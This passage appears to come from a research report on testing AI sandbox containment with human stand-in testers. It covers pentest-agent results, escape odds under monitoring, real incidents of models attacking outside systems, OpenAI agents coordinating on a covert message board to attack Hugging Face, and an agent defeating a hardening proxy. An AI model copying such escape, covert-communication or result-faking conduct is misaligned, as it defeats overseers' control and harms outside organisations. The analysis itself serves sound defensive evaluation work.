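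In ARTEMIS, the harness the team built, a supervisor model assigns tasks to sub-agents, which are model instances with task-specific instructions. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate while the rest of the work continued. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, with an average of 2.82. A separate module tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The team tested two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using several models, and scored the first ten hours of each.

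The scoring rewarded findings that were severe or technically difficult. The table shows four of the 15 ranked participants.

| Participant | Rank | Submissions | Valid | Score | Running cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |

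The multi-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The tenth had scouted the network from outside before receiving a test machine, and this head start may partly explain why they beat ARTEMIS.

ARTEMIS made more false claims than the human professionals did. Seven of its 22 submissions across both versions were invalid or duplicates, compared with two of their 71. False claims matter less in a containment test than they would to a paying client, because an agent that wrongly reports an escape is still contained. But they take time, and each failed attempt could set off an alert.

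Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the second-place version cost about as much per hour as a professional. Its full 16-hour run cost $944, less than half of what the study paid each participant.

The study can't show how much of the result came from working in parallel, because the team did not run ARTEMIS with its sub-agents limited to one at a time. ARTEMIS also kept notes, summarised its progress and started new sessions when its work appeared finished, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. A strong human participant noticed a vulnerable server, meant to return to it and never did, whereas ARTEMIS could assign a sub-agent to a lead immediately, which suggests that parallel work helped. ARTEMIS used about three sub-agents under one supervisor, which is more like a small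 team than a thousand separate attempts.

The evidence on blind spots is clearer. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of certain Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS works by typing commands, and it missed this flaw until the team gave it hints. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server. None of the people did, because they gave up when their browsers refused to load its page. More copies of ARTEMIS might well have kept missing the Windows flaw, and more people with the same browsers might well have kept missing the one in the server.

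Changing the prompt can help an AI system find flaws it missed. The team took four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and asked the GPT-5 version to look for each one, with five levels of hint. It succeeded in 8 of 20 tries and found every flaw at least once. It had the skill to exploit them but had not looked for them. It found one flaw with a slight hint but not with a stronger one, so chance probably played a part too.

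Together the participants found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, and most of the rest were each found by only one or two people. Some of this variation between people must come from the size of the network, which nobody could cover in ten hours, so testers in a small sandbox would probably overlap more. Still, an organiser who can pay for five attempts will probably learn more from five people than from one person trying five times. If each of the five had an independent 30 per cent chance of escaping the sandbox, at least one would escape 83 per cent of the time.

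The study was small, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models also date from 2025, so a current version of ARTEMIS would probably do better.

### When the first alert stops every copy

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that nobody interferes. Suppose instead that the first alert from any copy stops all of them. Each run can then end with an escape, with chance *p*, with an alert, with chance *d*, or with neither. The chance that the first run escapes is *p*. The chance that the first run ends with neither and the second escapes is (1 − *p* − *d*) × *p*, and so on. With no limit on the number of runs, these terms add up to

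*p* / (*p* + *d*).

With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, the chance of an escape before the first alert is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Without detection, the chance of an escape would be 63 per cent after 1,000 runs and would approach 100 per cent with more runs. With detection, the risk depends only on the ratio of *p* to *d*, so keeping it to 5 per cent requires an alert to be 19 times as likely as an escape.

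Having many copies can work against the AI. A careful professional with one attempt may not set off an alert, but among hundreds of copies some will probably make a mistake that does, and the first such mistake ends the attempt for all of them. An exercise with one cautious tester may therefore make this kind of containment look weaker than it is.

The 9 per cent assumes that the stop takes effect at once. If *m* further runs reach their end first, each still with chance *p* of escaping, the total becomes

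*p* / (*p* + *d*) + *d* / (*p* + *d*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*].

The chance of an escape rises to about 18 per cent with *m* = 100 and to about 67 per cent with *m* = 1,000. A company that starts all its copies at once and receives the alert near the end gains almost nothing from stopping them.

The rule also has to apply to every copy. Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a human. Unless the human stops the other runs, they continue, and the chance that at least one of *N* runs escapes is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that a run escapes without an alert stopping it first. A monitor that fails to recognise a technique in one run will probably fail to recognise it in every other run that uses it.

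Organisers should match an alert's effect on the human tester to the effect it would have on the AI system's copies. If one alert would stop all the copies, it should also end the tester's exercise. If it would end only one run, the tester should be allowed to start again.

### Anthropic's review of its own runs

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into real organisations' systems.

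In each of these cases, a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet connection open, so the models did not escape from a sealed sandbox. The prompt had told them that they had no internet access. Their task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and they mostly assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

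The six runs were not independent, because four came from a single evaluation in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In all four, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, but this is not the *p* in the formulas, because the models were not trying to get out and many of the runs may have taken place in properly closed environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that the first search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same partner built the environments in all four cases.

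Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Almost all the difference comes from which records Anthropic counted. A more useful rate would count only the runs in environments with the open connection.

The wider search also suggests why a company might hesitate to stop every copy at the first alert. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, or about one in 52. That stage was meant to flag broadly, and a live monitor would presumably be more selective. But if a monitor flagged runs that often and every alert stopped all the copies, large evaluations would be almost impossible.

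Anthropic says that before the review it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally had automated tools check only a sample of records after the runs. If such a check covered a tenth of all runs (an assumed figure), it would have about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, but it would come too late to prevent a break-in.

A human tester assigned to escape one of these environments would probably have tried the internet connection within minutes and found it open. The partner could then have closed it before the evaluations began. But the tester would have had to work in an affected environment, because failing to escape a properly sealed one would have shown nothing about the others.

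## Memory and planning across episodes

A stand-in tester remembers earlier visits to the sandbox and can put an escape together over several sessions. This memory is a pessimistic mismatch with a stateless agent, which has to complete an escape within a single run. But between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes that later runs found and used. Organisers therefore need to check that an agent is stateless before they correct for the tester's memory.

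### What a person keeps and a model loses

Between sessions, a tester remembers which attempts failed and facts about the sandbox, such as which services it can reach. The tester can also follow a plan that spans several sessions, for example by requesting access on Monday, receiving it on Wednesday and using it on Thursday.

According to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), an agent loses its observations, tool outputs and reasoning when a session ends or its context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) runs out. The agent keeps what the model learned in training. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents meant to improve with experience, compares this to episodic amnesia, in which patients keep their skills but cannot form lasting memories of particular events. On its hundredth run, such an agent would attack the sandbox as skilfully as on its first, but would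 know no more about the sandbox. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a programming assistant that rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the change that broke the software on Friday.

People also turn experience into habit. A tester who has crashed the sandbox twice with the same command will probably hesitate before typing it again. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested whether 17 models similarly turn experience into automatic behaviour, and none scored above 66 per cent. The models did much worse at learning to hold back from something (17.6 per cent) than at acquiring a preference (75 per cent). An agent may therefore repeat a failed attempt while the failure is still in its context, and giving it a notebook would not necessarily fix this.

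### Three facts, with and without memory

Suppose an escape needs three facts, and a player has a 0.2 chance of finding each one in any given session, independently of the others. These figures illustrate the effect of memory and are not estimates for any real sandbox.

A player without memory has to find all three facts in the same session. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the player needs 1/0.008 = 125 sessions on average. A player with memory can collect the facts one at a time, and the chance of having all three by session *n* is (1 − 0.8^*n*)^3. Adding up the chances that the search is still unfinished after 0, 1, 2 and more sessions gives an average of 8.7 sessions.

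| Facts needed | Average sessions without memory | Average sessions with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 125 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 625 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10.7 |

Memory makes no difference to an escape that needs only one fact. Each further fact multiplies the average number of sessions needed by five for a player without memory, but adds fewer and fewer sessions for a player with it. In an exercise with one session a day for three working weeks, a tester would have a 90 per cent chance of collecting three facts, while an agent that kept no memory between its 15 runs would have an 11 per cent chance.

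If each fact shows where to look for the next, a player with memory has to find them in a fixed order and needs 15 sessions on average instead of nine, which is still far fewer than 125.

Remembering failures helps less than remembering partial successes. If a sandbox has ten possible exits, one of which works, and a player tries one per session, a tester who never repeats a failure needs 5.5 sessions on average. An agent that picks at random each time needs ten. A real model may do worse, because it does not pick at random. If it tries the same wrong exit every session, it will never find the one that works.

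Longer runs make up for much of the lost memory. If one run lasts as long as four of the original sessions, the chance of finding each fact in it rises to 59 per cent and the chance of finding all three to about 21 per cent. The agent then needs about five long runs, or 19 of the original sessions. An organiser who assumes short runs will exaggerate the tester's advantage over an agent that works for days without a break.

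### How state survives the end of a run

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that "stateless" means only that a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, stay fixed during ordinary use. Information can also be stored in the current context, or in logs, profiles and documents that a product inserts into later prompts. Whether an agent remembers an earlier run therefore depends on the system around the model as well as the model itself.

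Many developers add memory on purpose. A harness may save an agent's notes at the end of a run and supply them at the start of the next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) mentions one such system, WebCoach, which uses memory from earlier sessions to improve its guidance. An organiser can usually learn about such a feature by asking the developers.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models often benefit from records of individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into lasting general lessons. Agents that could choose what to do with their records kept the episodes by default and outperformed agents that had to condense them. An agent that keeps rewriting its notes may therefore retain less useful information than a human tester with an ordinary logbook.

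Memory can also arise by accident, wherever one run can write something that another can read. A shared cache, a software library or a log may be enough. An agent may leave a file there for its own later use, and a different agent may find it. Once agents realise that others are reading, they can leave messages on purpose.

Training can also carry behaviour across episodes, though less directly. If developers train a model on its own runs and reward behaviour that worked, later versions may repeat it without any record of the run where it first appeared. Such training is more likely to pass on a habit than a particular password, but a habit of looking for other agents' notes can be valuable in itself.

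*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that a typical agent log keeps the text of what happened but not its source, its time or how far to trust it. Without those details, an owner who wants to delete only what an agent learned while probing the sandbox cannot easily tell which entries to remove.

### Notes in a package service

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident involved several of these routes at once. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but many of them installed software through the same internal package service using the same credentials.

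On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on web pages it could not reach. It tried and failed to get internet access through the package service, leaving a file there as a side effect. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach either. According to OpenAI, it left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes on 13 May and added their own. They did not have to break in to use this first message board, because OpenAI had given them the credentials.

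OpenAI says that such exchanges often began when one agent wrote something down as external memory. An internal team saw agents using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this use was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

After the agents' traffic knocked out the package service in early July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which also erased the board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) date the wipe to 6 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks.

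After evaluations restarted, the wipe delayed the agents by less than a day. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The first runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were again leaving one another messages in the package service. At about 23:00, an agent that had not seen those messages started the main board by posting a request for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

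Training may help to explain why the board came back so quickly. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity while the first board was in use. The company later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the agents think of a message board more readily. That does not show that the weights preserved any fact from the old board.

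The agents could also have reinvented it. The agent that started the main board noticed traces of other agents in the package service and worked out that it could ask them for help. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Copies of one model reason alike, so they can arrive at the same idea without remembering it. Deleting files doesn't prevent this reinvention or a habit acquired in training.

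Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The large majority of the agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

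### Handing over the work

Ten hours after the first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading it, the new agent concluded that it didn't need to examine a piece of source code because the founder had already done so. Wijk and colleagues report that the new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Nine of the 30 agents they picked at random had received work that traced back to the new agent.

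This is much of what a human tester carries over from one day to the next: facts, a record of what has been tried, and a plan. A plan could also stay on the board until another agent took it up. On the morning of 9 July, the founder asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, because it thought a restricted dataset there might help. About a day later, another agent found some exposed on the public internet and posted them. On 11 July, after an agent showed it could extract data from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others left their own projects to join in.

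Messages on the board also survived crashes that erased an agent's own memory. Some sandboxes crashed and returned to an earlier state, and the agents inside them lost whatever they had learned since. Agents began to back up their notes on the board. A few arranged for the board to receive, after their runs had ended, information about how the benchmark scored their answers.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All 11 of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity fell steeply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but the board remained, and a later wave of agents found it and adopted some of its conventions. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier runs had left in the package service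 and used it to regain administrator access.

Shared memory can preserve mistakes too. Within hours of the board's founding, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. An agent working alone might have done so and stopped, but the mistaken belief spread across the board, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around the supposed check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

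### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, along with a copy of the board. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the period formally began on 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

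The best evidence that state survived for weeks is the May notes, the role of training, and a different model's reuse of old material on 19 July. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which is a serious gap for the question of memory. The outside investigation independently supports a narrower finding, that agents shared notes across separate runs for several days.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the runs that produced them and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Some messages that agents exchanged through outside services are missing from the data. The figure of 700 attackers is rougher, since some agents may have joined only briefly.

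The agents' motives are harder to establish. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Agents had faked results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were all small tests. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from their report.

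The board's contribution remains uncertain because nobody has run the same evaluation with it closed. The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent would probably have missed. They add that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

### Making a tester forget

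If the agent really is stateless, organisers can try to prevent testers from carrying knowledge from one session to the next. The most thorough method is to use a new tester for each session and forbid the testers to talk to one another. At the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each professional in their comparison with ARTEMIS, the 125 sessions in the example would cost $250,000. With only 15 new testers, the chance of an escape would be 11 per cent, so the exercise would usually end without one and show little.

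Fresh testers also vary more than copies of one model do, and they may have heard about the sandbox from colleagues.

A relay of testers suits an agent that can leave files behind. Each tester works for one session, and the next receives only the files that the AI system could have written, in the places where they would survive. The next tester gets a page of notes if the agent can save a page, and starts fresh if the agent can save nothing.

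Organisers have to pay for several testers and inspect every file. Each tester also has to spend part of the session writing and reading, which takes an agent far less time. A relay may help people more than it would help an agent, because a good professional knows what a successor will need. But Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the reader and the writer were instances of the same model. A human successor might spend an hour puzzling over such a message, so a relay can make containment look stronger than it is.

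A ban on carrying private notes between sessions is cheaper, since one tester can do all the sessions. The tester hands in the notebook at the end of each session and starts the next with a blank one. Notes should still be allowed during a session, because an agent can usually see its recent commands and their output word for word, while a person needs notes to keep track of them. Organisers should keep the notebooks because the sandbox's owners will need them to repair anything.

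Under the ban, the tester forgets long passwords and exact error messages, but hardly anyone forgets three important facts overnight, so the average in the example would stay close to nine sessions. The tester can also keep thinking about the problem at home, where the organisers can't enforce a rule.

Organisers can make the tester's knowledge out of date by rebuilding the sandbox with new names, addresses and passwords before each session. In the example, changing one of the three facts each time raises the average from nine sessions to only 11. Changing two raises it to 29, and changing all three restores the full 125. This takes work, and some facts cannot change without changing the sandbox under test. For instance, if the escape depends on a software flaw, the tester will still remember the flaw.

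None of these methods resets a person to the agent's starting point. A returning tester remembers at least the outline of what worked, and a new one either thinks about the problem differently or learns from the previous tester's notes. Organisers may do better to let the tester remember and to log the session in which the tester learned each fact needed for the escape. If the tester learned them all in one session, a stateless agent could have made the same escape, but an escape that relied on facts from three different weeks is much weaker evidence of what such an agent could do.

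### Pooled notes against one person's memory

Before choosing a correction, organisers can check part of the premise by leaving a harmless marker everywhere one run can write, then seeing whether a later run can read it. Any marker the later run can read proves that the agent can pass on state. Finding none doesn't rule out a route that nobody thought of, like the one in OpenAI's package service, and the check does not cover training.

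When an agent's runs are short, its sandbox starts clean each time, and nothing it writes reaches a later run, a tester who remembers earlier sessions has an advantage the agent lacks. An escape that the tester assembled over many sessions therefore overstates the danger from a single agent, while a failure to escape is stronger evidence that the containment works.

The match is fair when the agent can keep notes about as good as the tester's, or when one agent run lasts about as long as the whole exercise. Many of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days. For an agent like that, organisers should let a tester who works for a week use everything they remember from that week.

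Pooled notes can give the AI system more memory than any tester has. Suppose 20 agents run at once, each with the same 0.2 chance of finding each of the three facts, and they can read one another's notes before their runs end. Together, they have a (1 − 0.8^20)^3, or 97 per cent, chance of finding all three facts in that single session. If the agents were isolated, the chance that at least one of them would find all three would be 15 per cent. A tester with a perfect memory would need 20 sessions, or four working weeks at one a day, to reach 97 per cent.

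That calculation assumes that the agents search independently and that what one finds is true for the rest. Shared blind spots or passwords that differ from run to run would lower the figure. But if agents can share a board like OpenAI's, a lone tester has less to draw on than they do, even with memory, so the exercise would make containment look safer than it is. Taking the tester's memory away would make the exercise less realistic still. Organisers could instead give the tester a file of what earlier testers or agents have learned, or have several testers work at once with shared notes.

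## Knowledge of the system being tested

A stand-in tester often knows a good deal about the sandbox before the exercise begins. Organisers may have provided network diagrams and source code, or named a colleague who will answer questions. An AI agent usually starts with little more than a task description. If the tester escapes by using a document that the agent would never see, the mismatch is pessimistic. But an agent usually knows more than its prompt contains, because the model learned about public software in training, and it can learn more by exploring the sandbox.

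### Black, grey and white boxes

Penetration testers classify their work by how much the client tells them. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) match this information to the attacker the test should simulate. They use the box names only for tests of single applications, so the pairing below is approximate.

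| What the tester receives | Usual name | What the test simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than the addresses to attack | Black box | An outsider who works from public sources |
| What a person with ordinary access would know | Grey box | An employee, or an intruder who has already got in |
| Full documentation and source code | White box | A very well-informed insider, or no particular attacker if the owners simply want to find flaws |

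Giving testers more information usually saves money. Jisc's *Penetration Testing* points out that uninformed testers charge for discovering things the client could have told them. A UK ministry's guide, *How to do penetration tests*, says teams should share documents such as up-to-date architecture diagrams beforehand.

The NIST guide is stricter when a test is meant to imitate an adversary. If the same people will attack a network from both outside and inside, Scarfone and colleagues favour doing the outside test first. Otherwise the testers would begin the outside test with knowledge an outsider lacks, which would "reduce the validity of the test".

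Under the guide's rule for insiders, testers should get the information that somebody with their level of access would normally have. The rule still applies to an agent in a sandbox, even though the agent is neither an outsider nor an employee. For an AI agent, this is whatever the model learned in training and whatever it can find out from its position in the sandbox.

### What a model knows before it starts

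A sandbox combines public and private parts. The container software and the operating system are often open source, so a model may have been trained on their code, manuals and reports of past flaws. The names of machines, the layout of the network and the rules that trigger an alert are usually private. Organisers can't run a true black-box test of the public parts, because leaving a program's name out of the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training.

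SandboxEscapeBench uses only publicly documented weaknesses, and Marchand and colleagues say the harder tasks need either knowledge of a specific vulnerability or an attack in several steps. The models had no search tool, so they probably relied on knowledge from training when they solved such tasks. However, the sandbox could reach the internet, so the results don't prove that they did.

No person remembers the details of every published flaw, so a tester who isn't allowed to look anything up would know less than the model, which is an optimistic mismatch. Scarfone and colleagues expect testers to consult public vulnerability databases, and a stand-in tester should be allowed to do so too. The tester may then learn of flaws published after the model's training ended, but this is an unfair advantage only if the agent can't go online. The training date may matter little for an agent with internet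 access, as agents at OpenAI showed in July 2026 when they used a recently published Linux flaw.

A model may not need to have read about a flaw to trigger it. *CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. An agent gets a program's source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. If models mainly relied on memory, they should do better on flaws disclosed before their training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9 per cent of those and 12.5 per cent of the later ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7 and 5.6 per cent, respectively. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the four models compared.

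The comparison could have missed a real advantage from memory, particularly for GPT-4.1, because each model had only 88 to 142 later flaws to try. The description could also have hidden such an advantage by giving every agent much of what it might otherwise have remembered. But memory seems to have made little difference when GPT-4.1 worked without descriptions, since it solved 3.5 per cent of all the tasks and the same share of the later ones (5 of 142).

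*CyberGym* then gave agents the latest code of 431 projects and asked them to look for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 that nobody had reported and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Both models are now well behind the best. The source code of a public program is useful in itself to an agent that can read code this well. Organisers should therefore give the tester the source code of every open-source component in the sandbox, even in an exercise that otherwise withholds information.

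### What OpenClaw learned from inside

Private facts are harder to hide from an agent than organisers might expect. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI put the agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. At first, the sandbox blocked all outside network access, and the agent could reach only internal proxies that relayed its calls to language models.

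The agent identified AISI by name from domain names in network settings and security certificates. A username in the container's settings led it to the full name of an AISI employee, whom it took to be the person operating it. It worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and learned from its own configuration files how AISI routes and authenticates calls to models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes.

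AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. One countermeasure was a proxy layer that showed the agent only dummy keys and addresses, to hide whose platform it was on. The agent bypassed the proxy and identified AISI again.

AISI had asked the agent to look for this information, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gather while doing ordinary work. The agent didn't need to escape to learn these things, and an employee's name would not by itself help it escape from a container. The routing of internal traffic is more useful to an attacker, and a client would show a tester that kind of fact on an architecture diagram. An organiser who withheld the diagram to make the exercise realistic would have left the tester knowing less than the agent.

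The agent also concluded from what it saw and the model's existing knowledge of AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI mainly worries that such an agent may behave differently than in real use, or deliberately underperform. Removing more detail may not prevent an agent from working this out, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test. A stand-in tester always knows that the exercise is a test, so this particular discovery gives the agent no advantage over the tester.

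Organisers could run a similar experiment before an exercise and give the agent's findings to the tester. These would be the minimum an AI system could find, since another run or a better model might find more.

### What information is worth to an agent

Several benchmarks suggest that information makes a large difference to success, so organisers have reason not to ignore the mismatch. In *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 solved about 9 per cent of the tasks when given descriptions of the flaws, which had a median length of 24 words, and 3.5 per cent without them.

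In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications and on eight simulated company networks. At the lowest of three levels of information, an agent received only a starting address. At the middle level, it also learned which web pages had flaws, or received a map of the network. At the highest level, it learned the type of each web flaw, or was told about specific weaknesses in the network and given hints. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks with the least information and 33 per cent with more concrete hints. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent.

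Withholding the hints halved success on the web tasks and cut it by about a third on the networks, but many attacks remained possible. These figures probably overstate the value of ordinary documentation, because the most detailed hints pointed to the flaws themselves, which an architecture diagram doesn't do.

Most failures on the web tasks happened because the agents didn't find the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six interactions away. Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised their success rate by as much as 22 percentage points. A tester with good documentation can skip much of this search, which was the part of the work the agents did worst.

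Agents also overlooked information they could reach. On one network, they took control of a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have let them continue. A professional would probably have looked there first. Organisers should consider how likely an agent is to look for a fact, as well as whether it could obtain it.

Researchers disagree about which level of information is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the *CyberGym* level that provides source code and a description, because the higher levels "leak parts of the solution". *CyberGym* defends its highest level, at which the agent sees the patch, as a simulation of attackers who study a published patch before everyone has installed it. The right level depends on the attacker and on how quickly the system's owners install updates.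 If a sandbox's owners take weeks, an agent with internet access may well have read the patch before they apply it.

### The argument over secrecy

An informed tester may find escape routes that no current model would find. METR's tester at Anthropic had substantial access for three weeks and judged that many of the weaknesses depended on knowledge that models usually lacked. Owners who treat every finding from such a test as a current danger may spend weeks on unlikely risks while a simpler weakness goes unfixed.

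The opposing view is that owners should treat such findings as real, because they shouldn't rely on a model's ignorance. Security engineers call such reliance security through obscurity. A model may learn the facts from a document that somebody publishes or leaves where an agent can read it. The OpenAI agents that ended up attacking Hugging Face had read the published paper on their own benchmark. A company that trains models on its internal code may also teach the next model how its sandbox works. Marchand and colleagues released the 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench but keep a private set, presumably because later models may have seen the public ones.

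Better models also need less help. In the same search for new flaws in public code, GPT-5 found three times as many as GPT-4.1, although some of the difference may come from GPT-5's high reasoning setting. If the next model can work out a fact that the present one has to be told, keeping that fact secret protects the sandbox only while the present model is the one being contained.

Suppose an agent that knows a certain private fact escapes in half of its runs, and no agent can escape without knowing it. If an uninformed agent has a 1 per cent chance of guessing the fact in each run, its chance of escape per run is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, a hundredth of the informed agent's. Yet over 1,000 independent runs, its chance of escaping at least once is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 per cent.

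The result is very different if no run can guess the fact and a model can know it only from a leaked document in its training data. If the chance of such a leak is 1 per cent, the chance of any escape stays at about 1 per cent however many copies of the model run, but each newly trained model is another opportunity for a leak. Secrecy can therefore protect well against guessing and poorly against leaks, or the reverse, and an informed tester's success doesn't show which.

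It is reasonable to rely on a long random password staying secret, because nobody will guess it in any realistic number of runs and its owner can replace it in minutes if it leaks. A network's layout is less safe to rely on, because many employees know it, several documents probably describe it, and changing it may take months. An escape that works only because the organisers gave the tester a live password mainly shows what would happen if the password leaked. But if the escape works because the tester knew the layout, the owners should assume that an agent will soon know it too.

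Scarfone and colleagues list finding out how sophisticated an attacker would have to be as one use of a penetration test. A tester who starts with every document can show that a flaw exists but not how much work an uninformed attacker would need to find it. Owners with 20 findings and the staff to repair three this month need that information to decide which to repair first.

### Tracing each finding to the facts behind it

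Organisers can keep the advantages of an informed test if the tester records which facts each finding depended on and where those facts came from. Someone then works out how a model could obtain each fact. Suppose an escape needs the name of an internal service, which the tester read in a diagram. If the same name appears in a file inside the sandbox, the diagram gave the tester no real advantage over the model, and the repair is urgent.

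| Where a model could get the fact | How to check | What follows for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Public material in its training data | Ask the model about it in a separate run | Urgent, because every copy may know it |
| The sandbox itself | Have the agent explore, as AISI did | Urgent, though removing the fact may buy time |
| Guesswork | Count correct guesses over many runs | More urgent as the number of runs grows |
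| Internal documents or staff only | Search the files and training data the agent can draw on | Can wait, but check again when the model or its access changes |

If an escape requires several facts, its priority should usually depend on whichever is hardest for a model to learn. For example, the priority of an escape that requires a public flaw and a private machine name should depend on how easily the model could learn the machine name.

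The checks are better at showing that a model knows a fact than that it doesn't. A model may fail to state a fact when asked but still use it when a task calls for it, or it may underperform on purpose. If a check finds no sign that the model knows a fact, the repair should get lower priority but stay on the list.

The record also depends on the tester's judgement. Once people know where a flaw is, they find it hard to say how long they would have taken to find it on their own, and they may call a fact obvious because they have been using it for a week. Organisers can avoid some of this by following the order that the NIST guide recommends. The tester starts with only what the agent would know, and the organisers then release documents in stages, logging what the tester has found before each release. The reverse order would not work because testers can't forget what they have already seen.

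Staging shortens the informed part, when the tester is likely to find the most. An organiser with three weeks might give the first three days to the uninformed stage. Alternatively, the first tester can use everything from the start, and a second tester can then try to repeat the most serious findings without the documents, though this costs more.

An uninformed stage can also find flaws that a tester who had read the documents might miss, because documents describe the intended design and the actual sandbox may differ from it. In the misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic reviewed, for example, the internet connection was open although the AI was told in the prompt that it had no access. A tester who had read the same assurance in an architecture document might not have checked the connection.

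## Tools, rules of engagement and persistence

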